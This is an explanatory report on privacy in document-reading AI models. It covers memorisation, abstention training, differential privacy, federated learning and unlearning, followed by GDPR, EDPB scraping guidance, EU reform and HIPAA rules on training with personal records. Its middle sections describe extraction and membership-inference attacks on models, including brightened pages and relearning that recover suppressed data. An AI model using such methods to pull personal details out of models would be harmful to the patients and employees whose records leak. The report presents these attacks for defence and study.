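Small training sets of medical images can be particularly risky. *A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which generators leaked 59% of a small set of blood-vessel scans and 33% of a larger set of knee scans. Keeping the generator private does not fully solve the problem, because its output can also reveal information. *When Privacy Isn't Synthetic* (2025) describes an attack that needs only repeated samples from a generator. The attack uses dense clusters of synthetic records to approximate real training records.

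A hospital can reduce the privacy risk of synthetic letters by writing the templates by hand and drawing each diagnosis at random from a list. It can then add artificial blur, stamps and handwriting to the pages. Because this process uses no patient records, the document model cannot memorise any from these letters.

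## Training and unlearning methods that limit what a model reveals

When cleaning the data and using synthetic pages are not enough, a developer can change training so that the model memorises less, or train the finished model further so that it leaks less.

### Teaching a model to abstain

Ordinary fine-tuning for document question answering includes no questions that the model should decline to answer. Pinto and colleagues added some by copying the page in each training example, covering the answer on the copy with a white box, and pairing it with the same question and the target answer "answer not present".

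On the covered copy of Joan Pellow's letter, predicting the memorized word "epilepsy" raises the loss because the target has changed. A model achieves low loss on both the copy and the original only if it bases its prediction on the page.

After this training, Donut gave 2 memorised answers, down from 63, and Pix2Struct and PaLI-3 gave none. The models also scored 1.2 to 3.4 points higher out of 100 on new pages, presumably because they relied more on what was printed there. Two defences that need less computation, rewording each incoming question or adding a random six-digit string to it, worked less well. They left 25 to 40 memorised answers in Donut and Pix2Struct and lowered the two models' scores by 1.9 to 13.8 points.

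The protection mostly held on pages that differed from the covered copies used in training. Rotating or shifting the page, or rewording the question, recovered at most one answer from Donut, but brightening the page recovered six, including one personal detail. Some answers were evidently still in the weights, and the model had only learned when not to output them. Pinto and colleagues call the method a heuristic that a more sophisticated attack might defeat, and they did not test attacks that use the weights.

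Abstaining could also reveal that a document was in the training set. If a model responds "answer not present" for Pellow's covered letter but guesses a diagnosis for covered letters it never trained on, an attacker could identify the training letters by the refusals. Pinto and colleagues raise this only as a possibility. The risk would matter most where membership in the training set is itself sensitive, as with an HIV clinic's letters.

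The same idea should work for key information extraction, using blank pages with an empty record as the target. Xu and colleagues did not include it when they compared methods on identity documents.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the trained model. Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Priv Pruning*, give the standard definition. Take two training sets, D and D′, that differ by one record. For every set of possible results, a differentially private training method satisfies:

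Pr(result, trained on D) ≤ e^ε × Pr(result, trained on D′) + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure, often 0.00001. With ε = 1, including Pellow's record can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely, plus the allowance δ. With ε = 8, the factor is almost 3,000.

The definition also limits membership inference. With ε = 1, a test that wrongly flags 3% of records outside the training set can identify at most about 8% of training records (3% × 2.7). LIBRA found 38% of training invoices at that false-positive rate in models without this protection. With ε = 8, the formula sets no useful limit, although real attacks usually identify far fewer records than it allows.

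The usual training method is called DP-SGD. Each step works as follows:

1. Pick a random batch of records and calculate each one's gradient, the direction and size of the change it would make to the weights.
2. Shrink any gradient longer than a fixed limit C to length C. This is called clipping.
3. Average the clipped gradients.
4. Add random noise in proportion to C, then update the weights.

If the clipping threshold C is 1 and a smudged fax of Pellow's letter produces a gradient of length 8, clipping divides the gradient by 8. This limits the influence of the hard-to-read pages that would otherwise push the model most strongly towards memorising. The noise then obscures each record's remaining influence.

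The guarantee holds no matter what someone later does with the model, as long as they don't use the private records again. It does not prevent correct guesses, such as inferring Pellow's epilepsy from her prescription.

### One letter with ten questions

In differential privacy, the value of ε means little unless the reader knows what counts as one record. Wei and colleagues count an image and its text as one record. If a developer counts records the same way and trains on ten question-answer pairs about Pellow's letter, the guarantee covers each pair separately rather than the letter as a whole.

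Removing the letter from the training set means removing all ten pairs. Each removal can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e^ε, so together they can change it by up to e^(10ε). If ε is 1 for each pair, it is 10 for the letter, which allows a change by a factor of about 22,000. The allowance for failure, δ, also grows. If it is 0.00001 for each pair, the bound for the whole letter is about 0.13.

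The developer can avoid this by combining the gradients from all ten questions and clipping the result once, which makes the letter the protected unit. If the hospital has several letters about Pellow, the protected unit should be the patient.

In a contest on private training with invoices, Tobaben, Souibgui and colleagues (2024), in *NeurIPS 2023 Competition*, protected each company's invoices as a group, because several documents from one company could together reveal what a single document would not. Developers of text models protect different units. According to *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), the guarantee for VaultGemma, a model pre-trained with differential privacy, covers sequences of 1,024 tokens. A patient whose details appear in several sequences gets a weaker guarantee than the stated ε.

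### What the noise costs

Tito and colleagues trained VT5 on invoices with each company as the protected unit. The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly when the invoices were held in one place and when federated learning kept them with their owners. Before any training on invoices, the model scored 38.4%.

| Protection | Invoices pooled | Federated learning |
|---|---|---|
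| None | 81.8% | 79.3% |
| ε = 8 | 60.1% | 58.6% |
| ε = 4 | 59.7% | 53.7% |
| ε = 1 | 54.2% | 50.6% |

Even the loosest setting lost half of the model's gain from the invoices, but memorisation almost disappeared. With the invoices pooled and ε = 8, the model gave a hidden company name for 0.03% of invoices from companies in its training data, down from 3.55%. For hidden email addresses, the rate fell from 13% to zero.

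Membership inference accuracy fell from 59.7% to 51.7% for the attack that used partial knowledge of the training set, but only from 56.1% to 55.1% for the simplest attack, which was already close to random guessing.

The contest produced similar drops in performance. At ε = 8, the best entry scored 0.62 out of 1, compared with 0.89 for the best model without differential privacy. The winners used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, so there are fewer weights to add noise to.

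Nguyen and colleagues had worse results with Donut, using each document as the protected unit. At ε = 8, Donut's answer score fell from 50.1 to about 20 out of 100. However, their membership test did no better than chance on the protected model, finding 2.3% of training documents at a 3% false-positive rate, compared with 7.3% for an unprotected model.

Small batches probably explain part of that loss. Nguyen and colleagues used 16 examples per batch and noise of 0.58 × C. Averaging divides that noise by 16, but if all of Donut's 176 million weights receive it, its combined length is still nearly 500 times the greatest possible length of the averaged gradient. The noise partly cancels out over many steps, but larger batches dilute it further. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* reports that useful results depend on very large batches, which a hospital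 with a few thousand letters can't easily supply.

Results look much better in a newer experiment, in which Wei and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA, with 7 billion weights, to answer questions about text in photographs. Accuracy was 34.7% at ε = 1 and 35.5% without differential privacy. On questions about radiology images, a medical version scored 48.6% at ε = 1 and 49.0% at ε = 8. The scores barely changed with the amount of noise, so the private examples may have taught the models little that they didn't already know. Neither task involved scanned letters, from which the model may have more to learn.

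Another option is to train the generator of synthetic pages with differential privacy, as *DP-DocLDM* (2025) does for document images. This addresses the risk that the generator will copy patients' details into its output. A document model trained only on the generated pages has the same privacy guarantee.

A differential privacy guarantee also depends on correct code, because a small mistake in the clipping or noise can invalidate the stated ε. Tobaben and colleagues therefore required a mathematical proof with each entry and inspected the programs by hand. A model trained with differential privacy may still give a wrong answer where it should give none. In one of Tito and colleagues' examples, such a model answered a question about a hidden company with a person's name. Differential privacy and abstention training solve different problems, so a developer could reasonably use both.

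### Federated learning

Federated learning lets several organisations train one model without pooling their files. In each round, a central server sends the current model to some of them. Each trains it on its own documents and returns the changes to the weights, which the server averages to update the model. In Tito and colleagues' experiment, ten clients held the invoices, and two took part in each of ten rounds.

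With federated learning, three hospitals could train a model together without sending each other any letters. But the changes to the weights can reveal what a hospital trained on, and Tobaben and colleagues cite attacks that reconstruct training data from these changes. The finished model can also memorise Pellow's diagnosis and output it to staff at the other two hospitals. Federated learning therefore needs differential privacy, or some other protection, to limit what the model reveals.

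Federated training may also be unnecessary. One team in the contest trained on a single client's invoices for 16 passes and scored about 0.83, compared with 0.87 for ten rounds of federated training. A hospital with enough letters of its own could run the same comparison before sharing anything, including weight updates.

### Unlearning leaked pairs

Unlearning aims to make a model that has already memorised personal data behave as if it had never trained on that data, without retraining it from scratch.

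Most methods need a list of what to remove. A developer can't easily write one for a document model, because it may have memorised only a few dozen of its 5,000 training records. Xu and colleagues therefore let the model's own leaks supply the list. Their method, DRUF, keeps a frozen copy of the original model, called the teacher, and trains a second copy, the student:

1. Give the student 100 images without text, such as portraits cropped from identity documents, and ask it to extract the fields.
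2. Compare its outputs with the training records, and list every given name that it produces with the matching document number.
3. Give both models a blank image and measure how far the student's probabilities for each listed name and number have moved from the teacher's. Train the student to increase that distance.
4. At the same time, train the student to match the teacher on ordinary documents, so that it can still read them.
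5. After 500 training steps, test the student again and make a new list.

The distance in step 3 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, averaged over the tokens in a field. If K₁ is the distance for the name and K₂ the distance for the number, the loss for forgetting is:

L = −K₁ × K₂

Multiplying the distances makes each one's effect on the loss depend on the other. Suppose the name's distance, K₁, is 0.5 and the other field's distance, K₂, is 2. Raising K₁ by 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.2, while raising K₂ by 0.1 lowers it by only 0.05. Training therefore pushes harder on the name, which has moved less. A hospital could apply the same formula to patients' names and diagnoses, though Xu and colleagues tested only identity documents.

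### How the methods compare

Xu and colleagues compared DRUF with six other methods on LLaVA-1.5 trained on DocXPand-25k. They counted a leak when the model gave an exact given name with its exact document number. The extraction score is the average similarity between the model's answers and the correct ones on ordinary documents. A score of 1 is perfect.

| Method | Leak rate on uninformative images | Different people exposed | Extraction score |
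|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | 64.2% | 62 | 0.852 |
| Gradient ascent | 0% | 0 | 0.119 |
| Gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other outputs | 0.1% | 2 | 0.259 |
| SCRUB | 4.9% | 34 | 0.837 |
| Preference training | 63.3% | 78 | 0.852 |
| Training on wrong answers | 42.8% | 90 | 0.852 |
| Differential privacy | 26.8% | 25 | 0.873 |
| DRUF | 0.1% | 5 | 0.808 |

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by raising the loss on the leaked pairs. It stopped the leaks by damaging the model so much that its outputs became repetitive and disordered. SCRUB also uses a teacher model and a student model, but works on whole records from a fixed list. It kept more of the model's reading ability than DRUF but still exposed 34 people.

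Preference training to make the model favour "REDACTED" over the leaked name and number had almost no effect on the leak rate. This suggests that teaching a model to abstain is not a quick fix. Pinto and colleagues had included a covered copy of every example throughout fine-tuning, which gave the model far more practice at withholding answers.

The differential privacy result is weak evidence about the method in general, because Xu and colleagues applied it only to the sensitive fields and do not state ε. With a small ε covering each person's whole record, a model should almost never reproduce a random document number with the right name.

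DRUF's result also depends heavily on its settings. With 10 test images per round instead of 100, the leak rate was 22.8%. With 500, it was again 0.1%, but the extraction score fell to 0.306. The training had to include three ordinary documents for each leaked pair, because the extraction score was below 0.44 with one or two. SCRUB was unstable during training. Its average leak rate over repeated runs fell and then climbed back above 10% by step 1,500.

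Another comparison weakens the case for linking the two fields. In it, the untreated model had an extraction score of 0.999 and a leak rate of 22.6% on uninformative images. DRUF lowered the leak rate to zero and the extraction score to 0.996. NPO, a simpler method that treats each response as a whole, lowered the leak rate to 1.3% and kept the extraction score at 0.999.

Xu and colleagues also used the same kind of image to find leaks and to measure success. However, DRUF stopped the leaks from 1,300 written prompts given with blank images, which is better evidence that it works generally. The researchers report no attack on the weights and no test of whether the leaks return after further training.

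### Whether unlearned data can return

A hospital will probably keep training its model as new forms and letter templates arrive. In text models, further training can undo unlearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) shows that fine-tuning on separate, harmless data tends to bring back forgotten content. Ideally, this would not happen in a model retrained without that content. The study attributes such failures largely to syntax, the structure of sentences. If the same holds for document images, new discharge letters might be especially likely to bring back Pellow's details, because they follow the same template as hers.

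Retraining a model on the forgotten data is a harsher test of unlearning. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that Llama 2 rapidly recovered the data after unlearning with gradient ascent and two other common methods. Someone who already has Pellow's letter gains little from making a model relearn it, but the speed of recovery suggests that unlearning had only suppressed the information. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) suggest this happens because existing methods mostly change the dominant components of a model's internal representations, and further training easily reverses those changes. They got much better resistance to relearning by targeting the minor components.

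Other unlearning methods also resist recovery of the removed knowledge. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) removed facts on five topics from a text model and then retrained it on two of them. After 1,000 steps, the model answered only 9 of 60 questions on the other three. In the study's tests with harmless data, a rival method did worse, and its score for forgotten knowledge rose to 58%.

There is less evidence on multimodal models. In *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025), retraining on 20% of the forgotten visual data raised accuracy on that data only from 29.3% to 30.6%. *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a broader test, which also includes retraining on different but related data and using hints in the prompt to try to recover the forgotten knowledge. Nobody seems to have run such a test on a model trained on medical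 letters or contracts.

Further training can make a model reveal personal details even if it never went through unlearning, as the Enron study found with email addresses. Abstention training may also wear off with further training. Pinto and colleagues did not test this, so a developer should include covered pages in every later round. Only differential privacy gives a guarantee that still holds in full after the model is trained on other data.

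### Choosing a method by stage

A hospital fine-tuning a model should include covered and blank pages from the start. This roughly doubles the number of examples, but it improved accuracy in Pinto and colleagues' tests. If outsiders will get the weights, the hospital has a stronger reason to accept the losses from patient-level differential privacy. It should first measure how well the model reads letters without any private training, because the noise that differential privacy adds does less harm when the model already reads them well.

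If a finished model leaks Pellow's diagnosis, the hospital should take it out of use and consider retraining before it tries unlearning. Xu and colleagues trained each of their models on a single graphics processor, so repeating a fine-tuning run of that size without her letters is affordable. The hospital should then test the new model for leaks, because removing one person's data can expose another's.

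Unlearning makes more sense for a large general model that is too expensive to retrain, or as a temporary measure while the model is retrained. To recognise leaks, the developer would have to keep the original records, or at least their sensitive fields, which may be awkward if the patient has asked for them to be deleted. Whether unlearning would satisfy such a request is a separate legal question.

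Tests after unlearning should include more than the prompts that exposed the leak. *Rethinking Supervision Targets for Multimodal LLM Unlearning* (2026) uses adversarial prompts, questions printed inside images, and multiple sampled answers to the same question. A hospital could add portraits, blank pages, and Pellow's letter with the diagnosis covered, and repeat the tests after every later round of training.

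## Privacy law on training with personal records

Under the GDPR, a developer needs a legal basis to train on a personal record, even if the model will never reveal anything from it. Extracting, cleaning and storing a patient's discharge letter all count as processing personal data, so the law applies before training begins. In the US, the rules depend more on who holds the letter and how they got it.

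The UK has kept most of the GDPR's rules, but any new EU amendment would not apply there.

### Purpose limitation and data minimisation

Under the GDPR, an organisation must collect personal data for specified purposes and must not later use it in ways incompatible with them. Halden Freight collected Owen Tarrant's salary and bank details to pay him, so training a model on them is a new purpose. Under Article 6(4), the company must consider the link between the two purposes, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the consequences for Tarrant, and safeguards such as pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes). Training a model to help the payroll department find clauses in old contracts has a fair chance of being compatible. Selling the contracts to an AI company is much harder to reconcile with the original purpose of paying staff.

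The GDPR treats reusing personal data for scientific research as compatible with the purpose the data was collected for, if suitable safeguards are in place. This gives developers a reason to describe their work as research.

Data minimisation limits the personal data a developer may use to what the purpose requires. A large training set is allowed, but the developer must be able to explain why the model needs the personal data in it. In the Bangladeshi land-register project, thousands of extra index pages barely improved accuracy. A European office with the same result would struggle to argue that those pages were necessary.

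The developer also needs one of the six legal grounds in Article 6, such as consent, a legal obligation or a legitimate interest. Companies that scrape the web mostly rely on legitimate interest, because they have no contact with the people on the pages and can't ask for consent.

### Legitimate interest and a scraped résumé

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, explained how it would apply these rules in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*. It adopted the draft for consultation on 7 July 2026 and took comments until 30 October, but does not seem to have published a final version yet. The draft covers private bodies that scrape outside sources or reuse a dataset that someone else scraped. It does not cover an organisation's own files, although the GDPR still applies to those.

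A developer that downloads a ready-made dataset is responsible for how it uses the data. It could not defend training on CommonPool by saying that others had compiled the list of images.

A developer that relies on legitimate interest must meet all three of its conditions. Suppose it scrapes Tarrant's résumé from his own website to train a model that reads documents.

1. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. Developing a conversational assistant is one of the EDPB's examples, so this condition is easy to meet.
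2. The processing must be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive method would work equally well. The developer would have to explain why invented résumés, or real ones with the names replaced, would not be enough.
3. Tarrant's interests and rights must not outweigh the developer's interest.

The third condition, the balancing test, decides most cases. The draft's rule of thumb is that people who make their own data visible to everyone are more likely to expect others to process it. If Tarrant had posted the résumé on a platform that blocked scrapers and prohibited AI training, he could not reasonably have expected a developer to take it. The test also gives more weight to private information. The EDPB names financial data as an example, so a current salary on the résumé would count against the developer even though pay is not special category data.

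Other people's expectations matter too, not only Tarrant's. His referee, Miriam Voss, did not publish her mobile number, nor did his daughter publish her date of birth. The draft calls for particular care with data about children.

Copies make the test harder to apply. Many of the résumés in CommonPool were probably first posted on other sites. If Tarrant's website had a notice against crawling and an image site copied the page, a crawler would find the copy without the notice.

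Safeguards can determine whether a developer may rely on legitimate interest. In one of the EDPB's examples, a developer uses only freely accessible pages that people have manifestly made public themselves, limits memorisation, makes it easier for people to exercise their rights and lists its sources. In that case, the balancing test "may generally be considered as met". In another example, a company collects voice recordings to build a voice generator and takes no extra precautions, so it cannot rely on legitimate interest.

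The draft's suggested precautions against memorisation include removing duplicates, but a search for duplicate files would miss repeated questions about a single page. Pinto and colleagues trained on covered pages, which addresses the problem more directly.

The developer must normally tell people that it has their data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The EDPB contrasts two cases:

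- A developer collects a huge volume of posts, going back 20 years, from pages without direct identifiers. A public notice is enough.
- A developer collects recent discussions from a closed group of 5,000 people whose names and email addresses it has. It must inform each of them.

The law may require less individual notice from developers that scrape more data, because the number of people involved is one factor in whether contacting them would be disproportionate. A developer who collected 5,000 résumés would probably have to write to everyone, since a résumé usually includes an email address. A developer with billions of pages could argue that finding the résumés and contacting the people in them would be disproportionate.

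### Why a leaked medical letter is different

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing health data unless one of its exceptions applies, and legitimate interest is not among them. A developer who wants to train on Pellow's diagnosis therefore needs an Article 9 exception as well as a legal basis under Article 6.

For scraped pages, the most promising exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". The EU's Court of Justice interpreted it narrowly in a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority. The person must have intended, explicitly and through a clear affirmative action, to make the data accessible to the general public. The exception would not apply if Pellow's letter leaked from a badly secured hospital website or if her sister posted it, because Pellow herself took no such action. It could apply if Pellow published the letter on an open blog to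 tell other patients about lamotrigine, although the developer would still need to pass the balancing test.

Under the same judgment, if a company collects ordinary and sensitive data together and cannot separate the items at the time of collection, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. Pellow's address and appointment time are ordinary personal data by themselves, but a scan captures them in the same image as "epilepsy". The developer can't separate these details when it collects the scan, so it should treat the whole page as health data until it has removed the diagnosis.

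ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* observes that developers inevitably collect sensitive information, and that a strict reading of Article 9 would make large-scale training permanently unlawful.

The EDPB's draft offers a limited way out, based on a 2019 judgment about search engines, *GC and Others*. The court held there that the prohibition applied to a search engine within the framework of its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". The EDPB considers that this reasoning can extend to scraping for AI if:

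- the processing has relevant similarities to a search engine's;
- the developer collects sensitive data only incidentally and does not intend to process it;
- it is difficult or impossible to tell whether the data includes sensitive details, and so to avoid collecting them; and
- the developer takes measures to stop the sensitive data from spreading.

The developer must filter sources before collecting data and delete sensitive data as soon as it finds any, including when someone like Pellow makes a plausible request. During development, it must prevent extraction and provide assurance that the model resists state-of-the-art privacy attacks. After release, it must monitor the model's outputs and block any sensitive data.

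For a document model, the tests would presumably include those described earlier, such as hiding a diagnosis on a training page or submitting a blank image. Filtering the output is difficult. Blocking the word "epilepsy" everywhere would make the model useless to a neurologist, and blocking it only next to "Joan Pellow" requires the developer to know that the pair is in the training data.

None of this helps a developer who deliberately searches for discharge letters, because the collection is then intentional.

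A German court has used similar reasoning. In a preliminary decision in May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on public Facebook and Instagram posts. It accepted legitimate interest as a legal ground for the training. It also held that, for sensitive information about other people in the posts, the prohibition on processing took effect only when the person concerned asked for removal. Pellow could make such a request only if she knew that her letter was in the training data.

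### Objections to the scraping guidelines

Developers object mainly on practical grounds. Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web* describes incidental collection of special category data as practically unavoidable at scale. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) argues that the GDPR assumes that a company knows what it collects, while the draft acknowledges that an untargeted crawler may gather personal data its operator cannot inventory. Under the draft, the operator is still expected to show that it complies.

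This objection is partly valid for scanned pages, because OCR misses many words. But companies that build document models often run OCR on their training pages, as the developers of Donut and Docmatix did. A company that has already extracted a letter's text for training can't easily claim that it was unable to search that text.

Zyte's *Why Europe’s new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark* objects to the role the guidelines give robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which parts of a website to avoid. Zyte, which has a commercial interest because it sells scraping services, argues that turning a rudimentary, 30-year-old technical standard into a legal barrier would disenfranchise users and create accidental monopolies. The file is a poor guide to an individual's wishes, because the website's owner writes it. Someone who posts a résumé on a job site may never have heard of it. The EDPB treats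 the file partly as evidence of what users expect, which is reasonable only if they know about it. The board also asks developers to leave out sites that clearly oppose scraping, whatever the sites' users think.

The privacy group EPIC urged the board to tighten the rules further, arguing that violating people's privacy for profit is not innovation. The draft tells developers to delete health data once they identify it, which leaves a gap because developers who search less thoroughly will find less to delete. How well the rules protect Pellow will depend on how thoroughly regulators expect developers to search.

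### The proposed changes to the GDPR

The European Commission proposed two sets of changes in November 2025, both called the Digital Omnibus. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, handled them separately. One amends the AI Act, the EU's law on AI systems, and has been in force since July 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) describes changes to the Act's deadlines, such as giving existing AI generators until 2 December 2026 to mark their output as artificial. The other would amend the GDPR and is not yet law.

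The AI Act does not give developers a general right to train on personal data. Article 10 includes a narrow exception for using sensitive data to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems. Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026) summarises a paper in which Korff, an emeritus professor of international law, argues that the article's exceptions weaken data protection rules where people need them most.

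The Commission proposed adding Article 88c to the GDPR to confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. The member states changed course several times. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that their draft of 15 April 2026 explicitly rejected the article. *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says* (Tar and Newman, 2026) reported that new wording on legitimate interest had appeared by 21 May. In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complained that the draft had moved much of the reform into explanatory passages and regulators' guidance, which are not binding in the same way.

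The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, with the provision restored as Article 88bis. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, describes the main points:

- Companies may process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. The balancing test remains, and people keep the right to object.
- Health data and other special categories may be in training data only incidentally. A company that finds such data must delete it. If deletion is technically impossible, the company must stop the data from appearing in outputs or reaching third parties.
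- Pseudonymised data does not count as personal data for a third party who cannot identify the people in it. It becomes personal data again if that party passes it to someone who can.

*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. Negotiations can begin only after that, so developers must follow the existing GDPR for now.

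The dispute is mainly about how Article 88bis would affect the balancing test. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the text "digital expropriation". The Austrian privacy group argues that the text would make AI processing automatically lawful and put companies' profits above people's rights, even for people who were never customers. noyb adds that the listed safeguards repeat existing duties. An analysis by ztfr.eu, written before the October agreement, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about Article 88c, that it "clarifies, but it does not transform".

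The more moderate reading seems closer to the text that Cornelißen describes, because a company relying on legitimate interest would still have to weigh Tarrant's interests against its own. But noyb has a point about how companies would use the article, since a company that can cite a provision written for AI will find it easier to argue that its interest should prevail. In November, a coalition that included the French human rights league LDH urged legislators not to sacrifice citizens' rights to simplification (*Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026).

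For Pellow's leaked letter, the Council's text would write into law roughly what the EDPB now derives from *GC and Others*. This would give developers more certainty, since the EDPB's reasoning is still a draft and a court could reject it. A developer who publishes a model's weights could find it difficult to meet the duty to keep the data from third parties if those weights contain Pellow's diagnosis.

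### A hospital's own letters

Pellow's hospital obtained her letter lawfully, so the legal question is whether it can also use the letter for training. Article 9 has an exception for medical care and the management of health services, subject to professional secrecy and a basis in law or a contract with a health professional. Training a model to file the hospital's incoming letters might qualify as management, but training one to sell to other hospitals would be much harder to justify on that basis. The exception for scientific research requires a basis in EU or national law and specific safeguards, so whether it applies varies between countries.

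The EU's regulation on the European Health Data Space lists training algorithms among the permitted purposes for reusing health records. Most of its rules on reuse will apply from March 2029. A developer will need a permit from a public body and must work on anonymised or pseudonymised records in a secure computing environment. Patients can opt out of having their records reused. Only non-personal data may leave the environment, so a developer may have to show that a trained model has not memorised anyone's details before taking it out.

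HIPAA does not mention AI training, so an American hospital that wants to train a model on protected health information without patients' authorisation has to fit the training into an existing category, such as treatment, payment or "health care operations". Health care operations include assessing and improving quality, provided that obtaining generalisable knowledge is not the primary purpose. Training a model to sort the hospital's own letters plausibly qualifies. The hospital should still use only the minimum information necessary, which may mean leaving out the diagnosis if the model only needs to find names and appointment dates.

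A project meant to produce generalisable knowledge counts as research, so the hospital needs each patient's authorisation or a waiver from an ethics or privacy board, unless it uses a limited data set. A limited data set omits names, record numbers and other direct identifiers but may keep dates and towns. The recipient must sign an agreement not to identify the patients. The set could still include the date of Pellow's visit to the epilepsy clinic, so much of the protection comes from the agreement.

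A company hired to digitise a hospital's letters has less freedom to use them than the hospital does. It may generally use them only for the services in its contract, which usually don't include improving its own product for other customers. However, the contract can allow the company to de-identify the letters and then use them outside HIPAA's limits. That clause may determine whether patients' records end up in a commercial model. The hospital can sell de-identified records, but it usually needs authorisation to sell identifiable ones.

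Developers defend these permissions by arguing that better models improve care, and fine-tuning on hospital records has raised diagnostic accuracy. Critics object that patients have no say over the de-identified copy of their records, even though the de-identification software may have missed a name.

### Contracts that an employer sells

Consent is usually a weak legal basis for using employees' data. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, and an employee who fears losing a promotion or their job may not feel free to refuse. If Halden Freight asked Tarrant to sign a form allowing AI training on his contract, a regulator would probably doubt that he had a real choice. His consent would be more credible if refusing had no consequences, but he could still withdraw it later.

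Article 88 of the GDPR lets EU countries set more specific rules for employment data, by law or through collective agreements. These rules must protect employees' dignity and rights. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that merely repeating the GDPR's general provisions is not enough.

A later German case resembles the use of real contracts to develop software. An employer testing a cloud-based personnel system agreed with its works council, which represents staff, to upload certain employee details, but it also uploaded others, including salaries, home addresses and tax numbers. In December 2024, the Court of Justice ruled that a collective agreement must itself satisfy the GDPR's basic requirements, such as necessity, and that courts can fully review whether it does. In 2025, a German court awarded €200 to the employee who had sued. An employer therefore could not rely on a works council's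 agreement alone to justify training on salaries.

Suppose Halden Freight goes bankrupt and its administrator offers its employees' contracts to an AI company. Even if the administrator owns the filing cabinets or server that hold the contracts, the sale would need a legal ground and a purpose compatible with the original employment purpose. The buyer would need its own legal ground for training, and the employees would normally have to be told. Former staff are unlikely to expect their contracts to become training data, which weighs heavily against relying on legitimate interest as the legal ground.

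The Council's proposed rule on pseudonymised data could make such sales easier. If someone replaced Tarrant's name with "Employee 4417" and the buyer had no realistic way to identify him, the contract would not count as personal data for the buyer. But his job title might still identify him. In *AI Companies Really, Really Want to Buy Your Work Files and Emails*, EPIC quotes its general counsel, Mayu Tobin-Miyaji, as doubting that anonymising data can fully remove the privacy problems.

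*Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study, which concludes that the Commission's wider GDPR proposal weakens employees' data rights. Uber drivers have used requests for their data to defend their rights at work. Tarrant would need to make the same kind of request to find out whether Halden Freight had sold his contract.

The United States has no general federal privacy law for employees, and most state privacy laws exclude people acting as employees. The main exception is California, where a company covered by the state's privacy act must tell workers what personal data it collects and why. Workers can also ask the company to delete their data, subject to exceptions, or opt out of its sale. The act does not cover many small employers because they fall below its thresholds.

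Bankruptcy law also protects customers more than employees. If a company's privacy policy promised not to pass on customer data, the court must normally appoint an ombudsman before approving a sale that breaks the promise. The rule protects data about people who obtained products or services for personal or household use, not data about staff. This helps explain why the Spirit Airlines sale left out passenger profiles but included employee records, and why the flight attendants needed their union to negotiate limits.

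Buyers can argue that office records are hard to get elsewhere, that creditors benefit from the sale, and that training a model doesn't require people's identities. The last argument supports removing names before the sale, but linked records can still identify people, and employees never agreed to take that risk for the creditors' benefit.

### A payslip uploaded to a chatbot

Suppose Tarrant uploads a payslip to a chatbot to check his tax code, using a personal account that allows training. The GDPR applies, but the EDPB's draft guidelines don't, because the provider didn't scrape the payslip. The provider could claim a legitimate interest in improving its service. Its position is stronger than a scraper's in one respect, because it can tell Tarrant about training directly and give him a simple way to object.

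A payslip that shows a deduction for union dues contains special category data, because it reveals union membership. Sending the payslip to one company does not make it manifestly public, and leaving a training setting on is not explicit consent. The provider would need to remove the deduction before training or leave the payslip out. A provider that trains on millions of uploads may not notice the deduction, and because a payslip is a single image, the rule on mixed data could apply to the whole page. The Council's proposed exception for incidental sensitive data would help the provider if it becomes law.

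If a payroll clerk uploads the payslip to a personal account instead, Halden Freight may have to report a breach to a regulator, because it is responsible for keeping Tarrant's data secure. Companies must currently report a breach within 72 hours unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. According to Cornelißen, the Council's proposal would require them to report only breaches likely to cause a high risk, and would extend the deadline to 96 hours. Companies might then report far fewer such uploads.

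American users depend more on the provider's own terms. In February 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, warned that quietly changing a privacy policy to allow AI training on data already collected could be unfair or deceptive. A provider that clearly discloses in advance that it trains on uploads faces much less risk under that rule.

### Public information and disclosure in US states

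State privacy laws generally exempt "publicly available" information, so most of them would do little to restrict a developer who scrapes Tarrant's résumé from his own website. Virginia's definition of the term, for example, resembles California's.

Washington's My Health My Data Act is stricter about health data. Information counts as publicly available only if it comes from government records or widely distributed media and the company also has a reasonable basis to believe the consumer made it public. Pellow's leaked letter would not meet the second condition. Covered companies generally need consent to collect health data that is not necessary to provide a service the person requested, and individuals can sue over violations. The act does not apply to protected health information under HIPAA.

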